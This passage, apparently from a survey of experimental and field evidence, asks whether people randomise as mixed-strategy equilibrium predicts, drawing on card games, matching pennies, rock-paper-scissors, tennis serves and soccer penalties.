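The two results are compatible because the compression score uses only the player's own choices, while the computer's predictions also used who had won. Suppose a player always copies the opponent's last move. Against a random opponent, the player's sequence would look perfectly random, but anyone who knew the rule could predict every choice. Equilibrium requires a player's choice to be independent of everything the opponent can see, which no test of the player's sequence alone can check.

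People who play a game for years may get better at randomising in that game without getting better at it in general. Delogu, Barnewold and colleagues (2020), in *The Morra Game as a Naturalistic Test Bed*, studied a traditional hand game in which two players each show one to five fingers while calling out a guess at the total. They filmed 9 experts at a tournament in Sardinia and 9 American students who had learned the game in class. The experts' finger numbers were much more random than the students' during play, but the two groups did about equally well when asked to produce random numbers outside the game. The experts had little idea of how they had chosen their numbers. The groups were small and differed in age, sex and country as well as experience, so the comparison can't show that practice caused the difference.

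### Trying to be unpredictable

Being random and being unpredictable are the same thing in game theory, but people may treat them as different tasks. *The Paradox of Unpredictability*, a 2025 preprint, reports two experiments. In the first, people who tried to be random switched too often, as usual, while people who tried to be unpredictable repeated themselves too much. In the second, new participants tried to predict two sequences that a model had generated, one to match the statistics of each group. They found the repetitive sequence easier to predict, so trying to be unpredictable had backfired.

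In theory, a sequence that repeats 60 per cent of the time is as exploitable as one that switches 60 per cent of the time. The preprint attributes the difference in practice to how people learn. When they correctly predict a repetition, they expect more repetitions, but they don't similarly come to expect switches after correctly predicting one. A player who over-alternates may therefore lose less to a human opponent than to a good computer program. However, the guessers faced a model's sequences, not a person reacting to them.

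The experiment also suggests that over-alternation is a less fundamental human trait than the early studies implied. The direction of the bias can change with the instructions, or even with the hand movements involved, as with the rubber stamps. Studies find more consistently that people's choices depend on their earlier ones.

### Training

Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, thought randomising might be a skill that nobody had taught the subjects. People who had only heard violins on the radio would fail to play a Beethoven concerto on one, but that wouldn't prove that they could never learn.

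Neuringer first had seven students type 6,000 ones and twos as randomly as they could, in trials of 100. All seven differed significantly from a computer's random number generator on at least two of five statistical measures, such as the number of switches and the frequencies of pairs. One student, whose results Neuringer plotted in full, began with too few switches, perhaps because pressing one key rapidly was easy. The students then saw after every trial how they compared with the computer, and the experimenter suggested improvements. Each could earn $15 for matching the computer on all five measures over 60 trials in a row. All seven succeeded after 166 to 483 trials, which took less than six hours on average.

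Four high-school students then trained on ten measures, with less help and a stricter test. Each needed between 1,260 and 1,991 trials, or more than 120,000 key presses. On eight tests they had never seen, two students were indistinguishable from the computer, and the other two passed six of the eight. But when Neuringer joined each student's last 60 trials into a single sequence of 6,000 key presses, all four failed tests for patterns spanning four or five choices.

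People can learn to randomise quite well, at least over short stretches, but they need far more precise feedback than a game provides. Some of the skill lasts after the feedback stops. When the first seven students did another 60 trials without feedback, two still passed all five tests, and the group failed one test on average, compared with four before training. Neuringer didn't test whether the students would be harder to beat in a game.

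### Children and busy minds

If people learned to randomise in ordinary life, they should get better at it with age. Brocas and Carrillo (2022), in *The development of randomization and deceptive behavior in mixed strategy games*, tested 228 pupils aged 7 to 16 and 34 university students. In their game, a farmer plants flowers on one of three islands, which can grow 3, 4 and 8 flowers, and a pirate raids one island. The pirate takes the flowers if he chooses the farmer's island, and otherwise the farmer keeps them.

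The pirate is indifferent only if the farmer chooses the islands in proportion to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/8, and so plants on the richest island only 18 per cent of the time. The farmer is indifferent only if the pirate raids the richest island 65 per cent of the time. Most participants of all ages favoured the richest island as farmers, which was a mistake, and also as pirates, but not by enough. The adults came a little closer to equilibrium as pirates, but they too favoured the richest island as farmers. Almost everyone mixed, and few chose the richest island less than 25 or more than 75 per cent of the time in either role.

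In a version with feedback after every round, players of all ages also switched islands too often, especially those in seventh grade and below. Brocas and Carrillo calculated that this lowered the players' payoffs only a little, but that choosing the islands in the wrong proportions lowered them a lot. This makes sense, because wrong proportions hurt a farmer even against a pirate who doesn't remember earlier rounds.

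The news site Quartz reported on a study in which people did five tasks that involved imitating chance, including inventing a series of coin flips. Their answers became more irregular from childhood until their mid-20s. Age may help people produce irregular sequences without helping them see which proportions a game requires.

Keeping people's memory busy seemed to have little effect on how well they randomised in *Cognitive load and mixed strategies* (Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues, 2016), which is some evidence that limited memory is not the main problem. In the study, 130 students played 100 rounds of a two-action game of hide and seek against computer programs, while remembering a six-digit number in half of the rounds and a single digit in the other half. In equilibrium, a player chooses Down, the action with the larger prize, one third of the time. Against the programs that tried to exploit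 them, the students chose Down 54 per cent of the time with the six-digit number and 56 per cent with the single digit. They switched actions in 49.5 and 48 per cent of rounds respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their choices showed serial dependence in both conditions.

Players recalled the long number correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the single digit, so it did tax them. Yet they earned slightly more under the heavier load, mainly in the early rounds. Geng and colleagues found in 2015 that adolescents who scored better on reasoning and mathematics tests didn't mix any better. These results count against memory as the main cause of poor mixing in games. They also count against the defence that people mix imperfectly because good mixing takes too much concentration, since a distraction should then make their play worse.

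### People who mix on purpose

Many people vary their choices on purpose, even when it costs them money, although Rubinstein doubted that people often randomise deliberately. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave 84 people sets of 20 identical decisions on one screen, and later paid them for one randomly selected choice. In one set, the experimenter draws a ball numbered from 1 to 20. One bet pays $25 if the number is 15 or lower and $5 otherwise, and the other pays $25 if the number is above 15 and $5 otherwise. The first bet is three times as likely to win $25, so the best plan is to choose it all 20 times. Other sets involved a risky bet and a safe payment, or a game against an opponent.

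Across four such types of problem, 52 per cent of people mixed in every type and 17 per cent never mixed. Agranov and colleagues then tried to stop the mixing. They settled all 20 choices with a single draw, so that nobody could gain by spreading bets over different draws, but people mixed just as much. In an online version, they hinted strongly that they didn't want people to mix, which had no effect. People did mix less between a better and a worse bet when they made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted, but about 40 per cent still mixed.

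This mixing does not fit Nash equilibrium, which allows a player to mix only between equally good actions. It fits quantal response equilibrium better, since the mixers chose an option more often as its expected payoff rose. But that theory usually treats such choices as errors or the effect of hidden payoffs, and most of these people gave Agranov and colleagues coherent reasons for mixing.

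## Whether laboratory subjects play mixed equilibria

People's choices in a game may differ from a mixed equilibrium because they randomise badly, as they do when they try to imitate a coin. They may also have wrong beliefs about their opponent, or they may have noticed that the opponent is predictable and be trying to exploit it. Models of noisy choice suit the first case and models of limited reasoning suit the second. In the third, players are doing what game theory recommends against a weak opponent. We often can't distinguish these cases from choices alone, so we also need to look at the details of each experiment.

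### O'Neill's card game

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published a test of minimax play that researchers still use. Two players, Red and Black, each hold an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and they each show one card at the same time. Red wins if both show the Joker or if they show two different number cards (the Ace counts as a number). Otherwise Black wins. A round can end in only two ways, so attitudes to risk make no difference.

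If Black plays the Joker with probability k and divides the remaining probability equally among the numbers, Red wins with probability k by playing the Joker and 2(1 − k)/3 by playing a number. These probabilities are equal when k = 0.4, and a similar calculation gives the same mixture for Red. In equilibrium, both players show the Joker 40 per cent of the time and each number 20 per cent of the time, and Red wins 40 per cent of rounds.

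O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), in *Using Big Data and Machine Learning*, compared the results with their own data from thousands of players of the same game, using a King instead of the Joker. The figures are percentages:

| | Joker or King | Ace | Two | Three | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, equilibrium | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
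| Red, O'Neill | 36.2 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| Red, Hirasawa and colleagues | 35.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 41.9 |
| Black, equilibrium | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Black, O'Neill | 42.6 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 59.1 |
| Black, Hirasawa and colleagues | 36.4 | 23.6 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 58.1 |

All the averages in O'Neill's experiment are within four percentage points of equilibrium, and Red's win rate is within one. But the win rate is a weak test. If Red plays the Joker with probability 0.4 + a and Black with probability 0.4 + b, and both divide the rest equally, Red wins with probability 0.4 + (5/3)ab. Because the two errors are multiplied together, both players can be far from equilibrium without changing the win rate much. Even if both showed all four cards equally often, Red would win 43.75 per cent of rounds, compared with 40 per cent in equilibrium. *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle* (Eliaz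 and Rubinstein, 2011) describes data from a website where people played the game once. Both sides played the Joker too often, about 45 per cent of the time, yet their choices imply a win rate for Red of 40.3 per cent.

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined O'Neill's data and found less support for minimax play than O'Neill had. They found strong evidence that players' choices depended on their own earlier ones, and several players also responded to their opponents' past moves. Players did not get closer to minimax play with experience. Because a minimax player's past moves contain no useful information, Brown and Rosenthal inferred that the players didn't believe their opponents were playing minimax. If so, the players were right, since their opponents' choices did follow patterns, and their responses to past moves were attempts to exploit their opponents.

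O'Neill replied in *Comments on Brown and Rosenthal's Reexamination* (O'Neill, 1991). Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents*, count O'Neill among the researchers who think equilibrium describes play well in broad terms even though statistical tests reject its exact predictions. They also include Ken Binmore, Joe Swierzbinski and Chris Proulx, for a 2001 experiment. *Minimax Play by Teams* (Okano, 2008), however, lists that experiment and O'Neill's among those whose results are inconsistent with minimax play, especially for individual players. Both descriptions can be right, because the same data can fit equilibrium well on average and poorly for individuals.

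### How averages can fit when individuals do not

Suppose half of the Black players in O'Neill's game show the Joker 20 per cent of the time and the other half show it 60 per cent of the time. The average is 40 per cent, but Red could win 53 per cent of rounds against the first group by always showing a number, and 60 per cent against the second by always showing the Joker. Only the average would matter if people met a new stranger each round, as in Nash's mass-action argument, but O'Neill's pairs stayed together for 105 rounds, so each player's own mixture mattered.

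Averages can also fail to show patterns over time. A Black player who repeats the sequence Joker, Ace, Joker, Two, Three plays the cards in exactly the equilibrium proportions, but loses every round to an opponent who has worked out the sequence.

Okano's experiment separates these problems. In 2006, 18 pairs of students at the University of Tokyo played O'Neill's game as individuals, and 18 pairs of two-person teams played it after discussing each choice. Okano used colours instead of cards, because the cards seemed to make people favour the Ace. Both groups' average proportions were close to equilibrium. Each team's own proportions were also close, and the teams won equally often with every action, as the indifference condition requires. Neither was true of the individuals. Both groups' choices showed serial dependence.

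Okano traced the individuals' unequal win rates to two habits. Rounds in which both players chose the Joker tended to come in a row, so Black kept losing with the same action. Individuals were also more likely than teams to divide their choices equally among the four actions. Against a Red player who does this, Black wins 75 per cent of the time with the Joker and only 50 per cent with a number. Talking to a partner seems to have helped players notice that an action was doing badly, but it didn't make their choices less patterned. So people can choose actions in the right proportions and still randomise badly, although 18 pairs of each kind is a small sample.

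In *Nash at Wimbledon*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders found that the win rates of O'Neill's subjects fit the theory much worse than those of professional tennis players.

### What a large data set adds

Hirasawa and colleagues collected their data from an online course in game theory. Before the lectures on equilibrium, students found a partner, played 30 rounds with real cards and uploaded the results. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 2,589 pairs, or 77,670 choices for each role. Nobody supervised or paid the players, so conditions were less controlled than in a laboratory, but the averages in the table are similar to O'Neill's.

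Players tended to avoid repeating a number card. Red players who had just shown the Ace showed it again 18.4 per cent of the time, compared with 23.8 per cent overall. The rates were 16.1 and 21.4 per cent for the Two, and 14.8 and 19.8 per cent for the Three. The difference was much smaller for the King, at 33.3 and 35.0 per cent. Psychologists also find this over-alternation, but it isn't universal. In a regression on Red players' recent moves, showing the Ace once made another Ace less likely, while showing it three times in a row made another more likely. Such runs probably come from a minority of players who favour the card.

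To measure how much an opponent could gain from these habits, Hirasawa and colleagues trained a neural network on most of the data to predict Red's next card in the rest. Black lost 41.9 per cent of rounds, more than the 40 per cent that minimax play guarantees. A Black player who chose the best reply to the network's prediction in a given round would have lost 30.9 per cent of the time.

Most of that gain doesn't require a neural network. Red showed the King only 35 per cent of the time, so a Black player who always showed the King would have lost 35 per cent of the time. About seven of the eleven points therefore come from Red's wrong proportions, and about four from knowing what had happened in earlier rounds. Black players should have shown the King more often than in equilibrium, but they showed it less often, 36.4 per cent of the time. They can't have had accurate beliefs about Red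 and acted on them. The patterns over time were subtler, and the network's advantage over standard models of learning became clear only with about ten times as much data as a typical experiment provides. Nobody could learn these patterns from a single match of 30 rounds, although a person might have some idea of them from a lifetime of playing games.

### Changing one player's payoffs

One-shot games isolate beliefs and proportions, because serial patterns are irrelevant when people play only once. Goeree and Holt's subjects came close to equilibrium in the symmetric version of matching pennies, where 48 per cent of Row players chose Top and 48 per cent of Column players chose Left. Changing Row's prize at (Top, Left) doesn't change Row's equilibrium strategy, which is to play Top half the time. But 96 per cent of Row players chose Top when the prize was 320 cents, and only 8 per cent did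 when it was 44 cents. In the 44-cent game, 80 per cent of Column players chose Left, compared with 91 per cent in equilibrium.

Row players mostly chose the action with the larger prize, and this was the better choice in both games. With the 44-cent prize, Top paid an average of 43 cents against these Column players and Bottom paid 48. With the 320-cent prize, more than one in eight Column players chose Left, which made Top the better choice. Most Column players anticipated what Row would do, and the minority who didn't earned less. Each person made only one choice, so the results don't show that anyone failed to randomise. They depart from equilibrium because a few Column players chose the worse action, which was enough to make nearly all the Row players choose the same action as each other.

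The effect can persist with experience. In an experiment Jack Ochs reported in 1995, people who had played 50 rounds of asymmetric matching pennies still favoured the action with their own highest payoff more than equilibrium predicts. Ochs asked players to state how many times they would choose each action in the next ten rounds, so trouble producing an irregular sequence can't explain the proportions they chose. According to Leng, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, the bias in such repeated games is typically 10 to 15 percentage points, compared with 46 in Goeree and Holt's one-shot game.

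Leng and colleagues ran the 320 game and the 44 game at Tsinghua University in Beijing, with 50 rounds of each and a new random partner in every round. In the 320 game, Row players were on average within three percentage points of equilibrium and did not differ significantly from it. Column players were further from it. In one session they chose Right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent in equilibrium. They started at about 66 per cent and rose by a quarter of a percentage point per round, as if they were slowly correcting a wrong belief, but the other session of this game showed no significant trend.

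Row's proportions fit the equilibrium prediction, but Row players who mixed evenly gave up more than a fifth of what they could have earned. When Column plays Left 29 per cent of the time, Top pays Row 121 on average and Bottom pays 68. Goeree and Holt's Row subjects were much further from the equilibrium proportions but gave up only about half a cent.

Leng and colleagues suggest that people from collectivist cultures are better at seeing a game from the other player's side, a skill needed to find a mixed equilibrium. They also fitted a version of quantal response equilibrium in which players may care about each other's payoffs, and the best fit gave their subjects some spite. That could explain why Row players passed up money by not always playing Top. Always playing Top would have raised Column's average payoff from 60 to 68, which a spiteful Row player would want to avoid. The cultural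 explanation is hard to assess because the experiment had no American group. Row players with training in game theory were also closer to equilibrium, which suggests that knowledge of the theory explains part of the result.

### Opponents that never deviate

If both players are off equilibrium, it is hard to tell whose error caused the other's. Shachat and Swarthout therefore replaced one side with a computer. Sixty undergraduates played 200 rounds of a game with two actions. They played the first 23 rounds against each other, and then each unknowingly played against a program that followed the equilibrium mixture. Experimenters had used computer opponents of this kind since the 1960s, but had told subjects they were playing a computer.

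Half the students played a zero-sum game in which Row wins 1 from Column if both choose Left, 2 if both choose Right, and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses Left two-thirds of the time. Over the last 100 rounds, 20 of the 30 students made choices inconsistent with this proportion, and about half of the 30 made choices consistent with an even split.

The other game has a Gamble action that pays 2 or nothing and a Safe action that always pays 1. In equilibrium players gamble half the time and expect 1, the same amount Safe guarantees. Aumann had argued in 1985 that Nash equilibrium is implausible in such games, because players would be taking a risk for no reward. Of the 30 students, 21 made choices inconsistent with equilibrium, and 16 gambled significantly less than half the time.

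Neither result shows that the students made mistakes that hurt them. The computer's mixture made every action in the zero-sum game equally good on average, and anyone with a slight dislike of risk should prefer Safe in the other game. The experiment does show that people don't move towards the equilibrium proportions when there is no penalty for ignoring them. Harsanyi had worried about this weakness, and an opponent as inattentive as the average Black player in O'Neill's game may not punish players who ignore the proportions.

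Twenty-six of the 60 students also showed significant serial dependence, and 22 of those repeated actions too often rather than alternating too much. They may have stayed with an action while it seemed to be winning, which would be reasonable if they mistakenly believed the computer followed a pattern.

### Looking for the opponent's habits

In theory, neither player has an advantage in matching pennies. Eliaz and Rubinstein had 55 pairs play 24 rounds in which a "misleader" chose 0 or 1 and a "guesser" then tried to guess it. Guessers won 52.6 per cent of the rounds. This edge is small, but guessers would win only 52 per cent if both players independently chose 1 in 60 per cent of rounds. Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that people are better at detecting patterns than at avoiding them. But the edge disappeared when the guesser moved first, even though this didn't change what either player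 could see, and guessers won slightly less than half the rounds. In a version with neutral labels, neither side had a significant advantage.

The Facebook game Roshambull, which let people play best-of-three matches of rock-paper-scissors, provides far more data on the same question. Before each match, it showed players a summary of their opponent's past throws. Batzilis and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, analysed more than 2.6 million matches from the game's first three months in 2007. In any Nash equilibrium, players expect each throw to be rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, whatever the summary shows.

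Of the 7,758 players with at least 100 usable matches, 82 per cent had first throws that did not differ significantly from an even split of rock, paper and scissors. But 47 per cent responded significantly to the opponent's history, mostly by choosing the throw that beats the opponent's favourite. Both findings can hold because opponents have different favourites, so a player who always tries to beat them can use each throw about equally often and still be predictable.

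These players tried to exploit their opponents, and did so more as they gained experience. When the opponent's past share of scissors was one standard deviation higher, new players were 4.2 percentage points more likely to throw rock, and players with at least 100 past matches were 9.4 points more likely. They also responded more when the opponent's record was longer, which makes sense because a lopsided short record may be luck. With experience, they moved further from equilibrium and won slightly more matches.

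If players bet a dollar on each throw, the average experienced player would make about 1.5 cents a throw, while someone who knew how people respond to the summaries and chose the best reply would make 14.3 cents. To do that, players would need to remember their own past throws, which the game didn't show them. Hardly anyone could therefore exploit predictable players, so they lost little by being predictable.

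### Cycles in groups

Evolutionary models of learning predict that the most common action in a population playing rock-paper-scissors will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Wang, Xu and Zhou looked for this cycle in 60 groups of six students at Zhejiang University (*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, 2014). Each group played 300 rounds, with new random pairs in every round, and players learned only their own result and their opponent's action. A tie paid 1, a loss paid nothing, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group.

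On average the students chose rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 33 per cent and scissors 32 per cent, which looks like equilibrium. But most groups cycled in the predicted direction, completing a full turn about every 30 to 55 rounds. If everyone chose independently in every round, a group would rotate equally often in each direction. The cycles were no weaker in the second half of the session, and their speed did not depend significantly on the prize for winning. The lack of a significant prize effect is also hard to explain with the standard evolutionary models, in which equilibrium is stable when a win pays more than 2 and unstable when it pays less.

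The cycles come from how people respond to results. The students were more likely to repeat an action after winning with it. In games where a win paid at least 2, they tended to respond to a loss by switching to the action that would have beaten the opponent's last one. Suppose rock is common in a group. Paper players then win more often than usual and stay with paper, while scissors players lose more often and leave scissors. Paper becomes the most common action, and the same process then favours scissors. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review of this work, explains that the group can cycle even when individuals have no preferred direction of switching, as long as their chance of staying depends on the result.

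Wang and colleagues measured these response probabilities and used them to calculate how fast each set of groups should cycle, without adjusting anything to match the observed cycles. They predicted 0.035, 0.026, 0.030, 0.018 and 0.017 cycles per round for the five prizes, and observed 0.031, 0.027, 0.031, 0.022 and 0.018. A model in which players' choices depend only on their own last action, as they would if people were just bad at randomising, predicted almost no cycling. The cycles are therefore good evidence that players respond to one another.

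Responding this way didn't hurt the students, whose average payoffs were at least as high as in equilibrium for all five prizes. When a win pays 2, each pair shares 2 points whatever happens, so the average is the same as in equilibrium. Since each student met a random member of the group each time, no opponent could follow one person's habits for long.

In an earlier experiment, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, had players compete against their whole group. According to Wang and colleagues, the groups cycled persistently when players could change action at any moment and saw a display of the whole group's choices, but hardly at all when everyone chose in separate rounds. Wang and colleagues also found cycles in separate rounds, but these were slow and weak compared with the noise, so detecting them may take long sessions and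 many groups.

### Short-lived rules

Averages over a whole match may also hide changes in a player's habits. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), volunteers played 300 rounds online against a program that kept learning to predict their moves from the last two rounds. The analysis covers the 298 people who seemed to be paying attention. On average, they lost 15 more rounds than they won.

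Over the whole match, people chose each possible response about a third of the time, whether they had won, tied or lost. Arai and colleagues then tested 54 simple rules, such as "after a win, repeat", on short stretches of play. Many people appeared to follow a rule almost perfectly for a while and then abandon it. Their win rate jumped just after a change, because the program was still predicting the old rule. Arai and colleagues think that people imitate randomness by switching rules. If so, poor randomising and trying to outwit the opponent are the same behaviour, and a model that fits one fixed response pattern to each player will not capture it.

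The method for detecting changes produces many false positives, but it found about 80 changes per match in people and only about 3 in simulated players who chose at random. This is strong evidence that people aren't choosing independently, but weaker evidence about exactly when they change or which rules they use.

Arai and colleagues also asked 193 of the players to complete a questionnaire about traits associated with autism. Features of their play, such as which rules they used and in what combination, predicted some scores slightly better than chance, including those for social skills and a preference for routine. Fifteen people played twice, about ten minutes apart, and their habits in the two matches were only modestly correlated. An opponent who had studied someone's earlier matches might therefore know less about the next one than the idea of a personal repertoire suggests.

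## Whether experts and high stakes bring play to equilibrium

Most of the subjects in these experiments had just learned the game and were playing for small sums. Walker and Wooders compare them to newcomers at a poker table, who can learn the rules in minutes but still play badly. Professional athletes have spent years on one game, they earn a lot by winning it, and their opponents punish any habit they notice. Defenders of Nash equilibrium expect such people to play it, even if they mix their choices by instinct and couldn't calculate the equilibrium proportions. Public records of those choices let researchers test this prediction.

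### Ten tennis matches

Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten long tennis matches between top professionals, eight of them finals. They divided each match into four point games, one for each combination of server and side of the court served from, because the players' chances differ between the two sides. That gave them 40 point games and 3,026 first serves in which to compare how often the server won the point after serving to the left and to the right.

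"Minimax Play at Wimbledon" rejects equal win rates at the 5 per cent level in only one of 40 point games, where chance alone would produce about two rejections. In that game, Pete Sampras won 61 per cent of points after serving to Andre Agassi's left and 85 per cent after serving to his right. The same test rejects equal win rates for 10 of the 50 students in O'Neill's card game, where chance would produce two or three rejections.

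The order of the serves fitted the theory less well. The players changed direction too often in three of the 40 point games and too seldom in two, and the 40 sequences together contained more switches than independent choices would be expected to produce (p = 0.001). Among O'Neill's 50 students, 15 failed the same test. The best tennis players also switch too often, but less than students do.

### What a weak test can miss

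A test may fail to reject a theory because the theory is right or because there isn't enough data. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the theory when the theory is false. Walker and Wooders calculated theirs using the illustrative point game from the first section, with these chances of the server winning:

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 58% | 79% |
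| Serve right | 73% | 49% |

If every receiver leaned left only half the time, instead of the equilibrium two thirds, serves to the left would win 68.5 per cent of points and serves to the right 61 per cent, rather than 65 per cent each. With 40 point games, the test would detect this 58 per cent of the time. If receivers leaned left 60 per cent of the time, the gap between the two win rates would be three percentage points, and Gauriot and colleagues calculated that the test would detect it only 8.5 per cent of the time.

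A player could therefore make mistakes worth several points in a match without this test detecting them. According to *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025), a study of ten leading servers, the two win rates differ by five percentage points or more in 29 of Walker and Wooders's 40 point games. Colin Camerer separately raised the concern that choosing long matches might favour the theory, since matches may be long because both players are close to equilibrium.

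### Penalty kicks and mixed opponents

A penalty kick in soccer is another small zero-sum game. The kicker picks a side and the goalkeeper dives at about the same moment. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) studied all 459 penalties in the top French and Italian leagues over three years. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, used 1,417 penalties and looked closely at 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 each. He rejected equal scoring rates across sides for only two of the 22 kickers, and found no serial dependence. Perhaps kickers over-alternate less than tennis players because they may wait weeks between penalties and have less reason to balance one choice against the last.

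Penalties are harder to use as a test than tennis matches because a kicker rarely faces the same goalkeeper twice. Suppose a kicker scores 90 per cent of the time against a weak goalkeeper and 70 per cent against a strong one, whichever side he chooses. He meets them equally often, and kicks left 80 per cent of the time against the weak one and 20 per cent against the strong one. His scoring rates fit equilibrium against each goalkeeper, yet over all his penalties he scores on 86 per cent of kicks to the left and 74 per cent of kicks to the right. A researcher who treated the two goalkeepers as one would wrongly reject the theory. Pooling can also hide real mistakes, if the kicker goes left too often against one goalkeeper and right too often against the other.

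Chiappori and colleagues dealt with this by working out which predictions still hold when different pairs of players are pooled. One is that kickers aim at the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there, and this held in the data. The results were less favourable for the prediction of equal scoring rates. Among 27 kickers with at least five penalties, the test rejected equality at the 10 per cent level for five, when 2.7 rejections would be expected by chance.

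Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided the problem by having junior players take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents, and the results were consistent with equilibrium. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that most players fit the theory when the analysis keeps their opponents separate, but that significant differences appear when it treats the opponents as identical. Because these players weren't professionals, the experiment supports the theory but not the claim that only experts follow it.

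*Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play* also found equal scoring rates and no sign of serial dependence, using penalties from German professional soccer. Palacios-Huerta found the same in Diego Maradona's career penalties, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021). A single player's record is weak evidence, though. If a player took 50 penalties to each side and scored about 80 per cent overall, the two scoring rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before a standard test could tell them apart.

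### Half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues had far more statistical power. They used data from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, for 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009. After cleaning, the data covered 465,262 serves.

Walker and Wooders's test doesn't work on so many matches because it relies on an approximation that is slightly wrong for point games of about 30 serves. The error hardly matters over 40 point games, but it builds up over thousands. When Gauriot and colleagues simulated 7,000 point games in which every receiver played the equilibrium exactly, one version of the old test rejected the theory every time. Their new test calculates the exact probability of each possible division of the server's wins between left and right, given the total number of wins and the number of serves to each side. These probabilities come in steps, which the test smooths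 with a random draw, so its answer varies slightly from run to run. They therefore ran it 10,000 times on the same data.

In simulations of the illustrative game, this test had an 85 per cent chance of detecting receivers who leaned left 65 per cent of the time instead of two thirds. That deviation would make the server's win rates differ by only three quarters of a percentage point.

Men passed the test easily. On first serves from the right side of the court, they won 65.0 per cent of points when they served left and 64.7 per cent when they served right. From the left side, the figures were 63.9 and 63.8 per cent. The test rejected equal win rates at the 5 per cent level in only one of the 10,000 runs for men, but in 45 per cent of the runs for women. On first serves from the right side, women won 57.9 per cent of points when they served left and 56.6 per cent when they served right.

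It is up to the receiver to keep the server's win rates equal, so Gauriot and colleagues divided the matches by the receiver's ranking. Men equalised the win rates at every level, but among women only those ranked 17th or higher did. Gauriot and colleagues suspect that the serve explains the difference. Men's first serves average 160 kilometres per hour and women's 135, and about 9 per cent of men's are aces, compared with 4 per cent of women's. A man who leans the wrong way when receiving may lose too many points to stay on the tour, while a woman can make up for it in the rallies. If so, equilibrium play in men's tennis comes from selection as well as learning, and we should expect less of it in occupations where people can keep their jobs despite their mistakes.

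The women's mistakes were small. Receivers who leaned left 65.3 per cent of the time instead of two thirds would produce the same rate of rejection. A server who spotted this and always served left would win 65.3 per cent of points instead of 65, raising her chance of winning an even three-set match from 50 to 51.4 per cent. The actual gain would be smaller, because receivers would notice.

With so much data, serial independence is decisively rejected for both sexes. The average correlation between one first serve and the next in the same point game was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. At these averages, a man who uses both sides equally would switch sides about 54 per cent of the time, and a woman about 57 per cent. The correlation varied with rank for men but not for women. The estimates imply that a male world number one switches hardly more often than chance, while a man ranked 128th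 switches about 56 per cent of the time. In the illustrative game, a receiver who fully exploited the average pattern would lower a man's win rate on serve by about one percentage point and a woman's by just under two. Professional servers could therefore lose more points through these patterns than by serving to each side in the wrong proportions.

### When one serve changes the next

Serial dependence refutes equilibrium only if every point is the same game, and the last serve may change the next game. Suppose that receivers who guess the direction correctly return the ball better when it goes the same way as the previous serve. In the illustrative game, let the server's chance of winning the point against a correct guess fall from 58 to 54 per cent for a repeated serve to the left, and from 49 to 45 per cent for a repeated serve to the right. If both players look no further than the current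 point, the equilibrium probability of serving left after a left serve falls from 53 to 49 per cent, and that of serving right after a right serve falls from 47 to 43 per cent. In equilibrium, the server therefore switches direction more often than if each serve were chosen independently. An effect of this size would explain the men's average, but the women's would need one nearly twice as large.

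The effect has to depend on which way the receiver leans. If repeating a serve made the server more accurate wherever the receiver leaned, the receiver would cover that side more often, and the server's equilibrium mixture wouldn't change.

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) model the whole service game, in which one player serves until somebody has won at least four points and leads by two. Their model allows for the influence of earlier serves, which they call "muscle memory" and represent by the directions of the last two first serves. The server can aim to either side of the receiver or at the body. In equilibrium, a server who mixes over all three options must have the same chance of winning the game with each at any given score.

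They used records that volunteers had compiled to estimate the model separately for pairs of players who had met often, such as Roger Federer serving to Rafael Nadal. For each pair, they estimated how often a serve in each direction lands in and how often the server then wins the point. For nine of the ten elite pairs they focused on, their test rejected the hypothesis that the server has the same chance of winning the point with every serve direction. The exception was Federer serving to Novak Djokovic.

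Anderson and colleagues calculated the best serve at every stage of a game by working backwards from its end. With this plan, Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71 to 91.5 per cent, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83 to 93.7 per cent. A small advantage on each point becomes a larger one over a game. Raising a server's share of points won from 50 to 55 per cent raises the share of games won from 50 to 62 per cent.

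### How much to believe the gains

These gains assume that the receiver does not adapt. Anderson and colleagues estimated the success of each serve from matches in which the server was mixing, so Djokovic couldn't know where the next ball was going. Their best plan prescribes one direction at each stage. They advise players not to adopt it, because a receiver who worked it out would stand in the right place. They also calculated plans that stay partly unpredictable, which still beat the players' actual serving, but by less.

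Assuming an unsuspecting receiver doesn't invalidate the test, because any gain against such a receiver would be evidence of disequilibrium. But the size of that gain doesn't predict what Nadal would win by following the plan.

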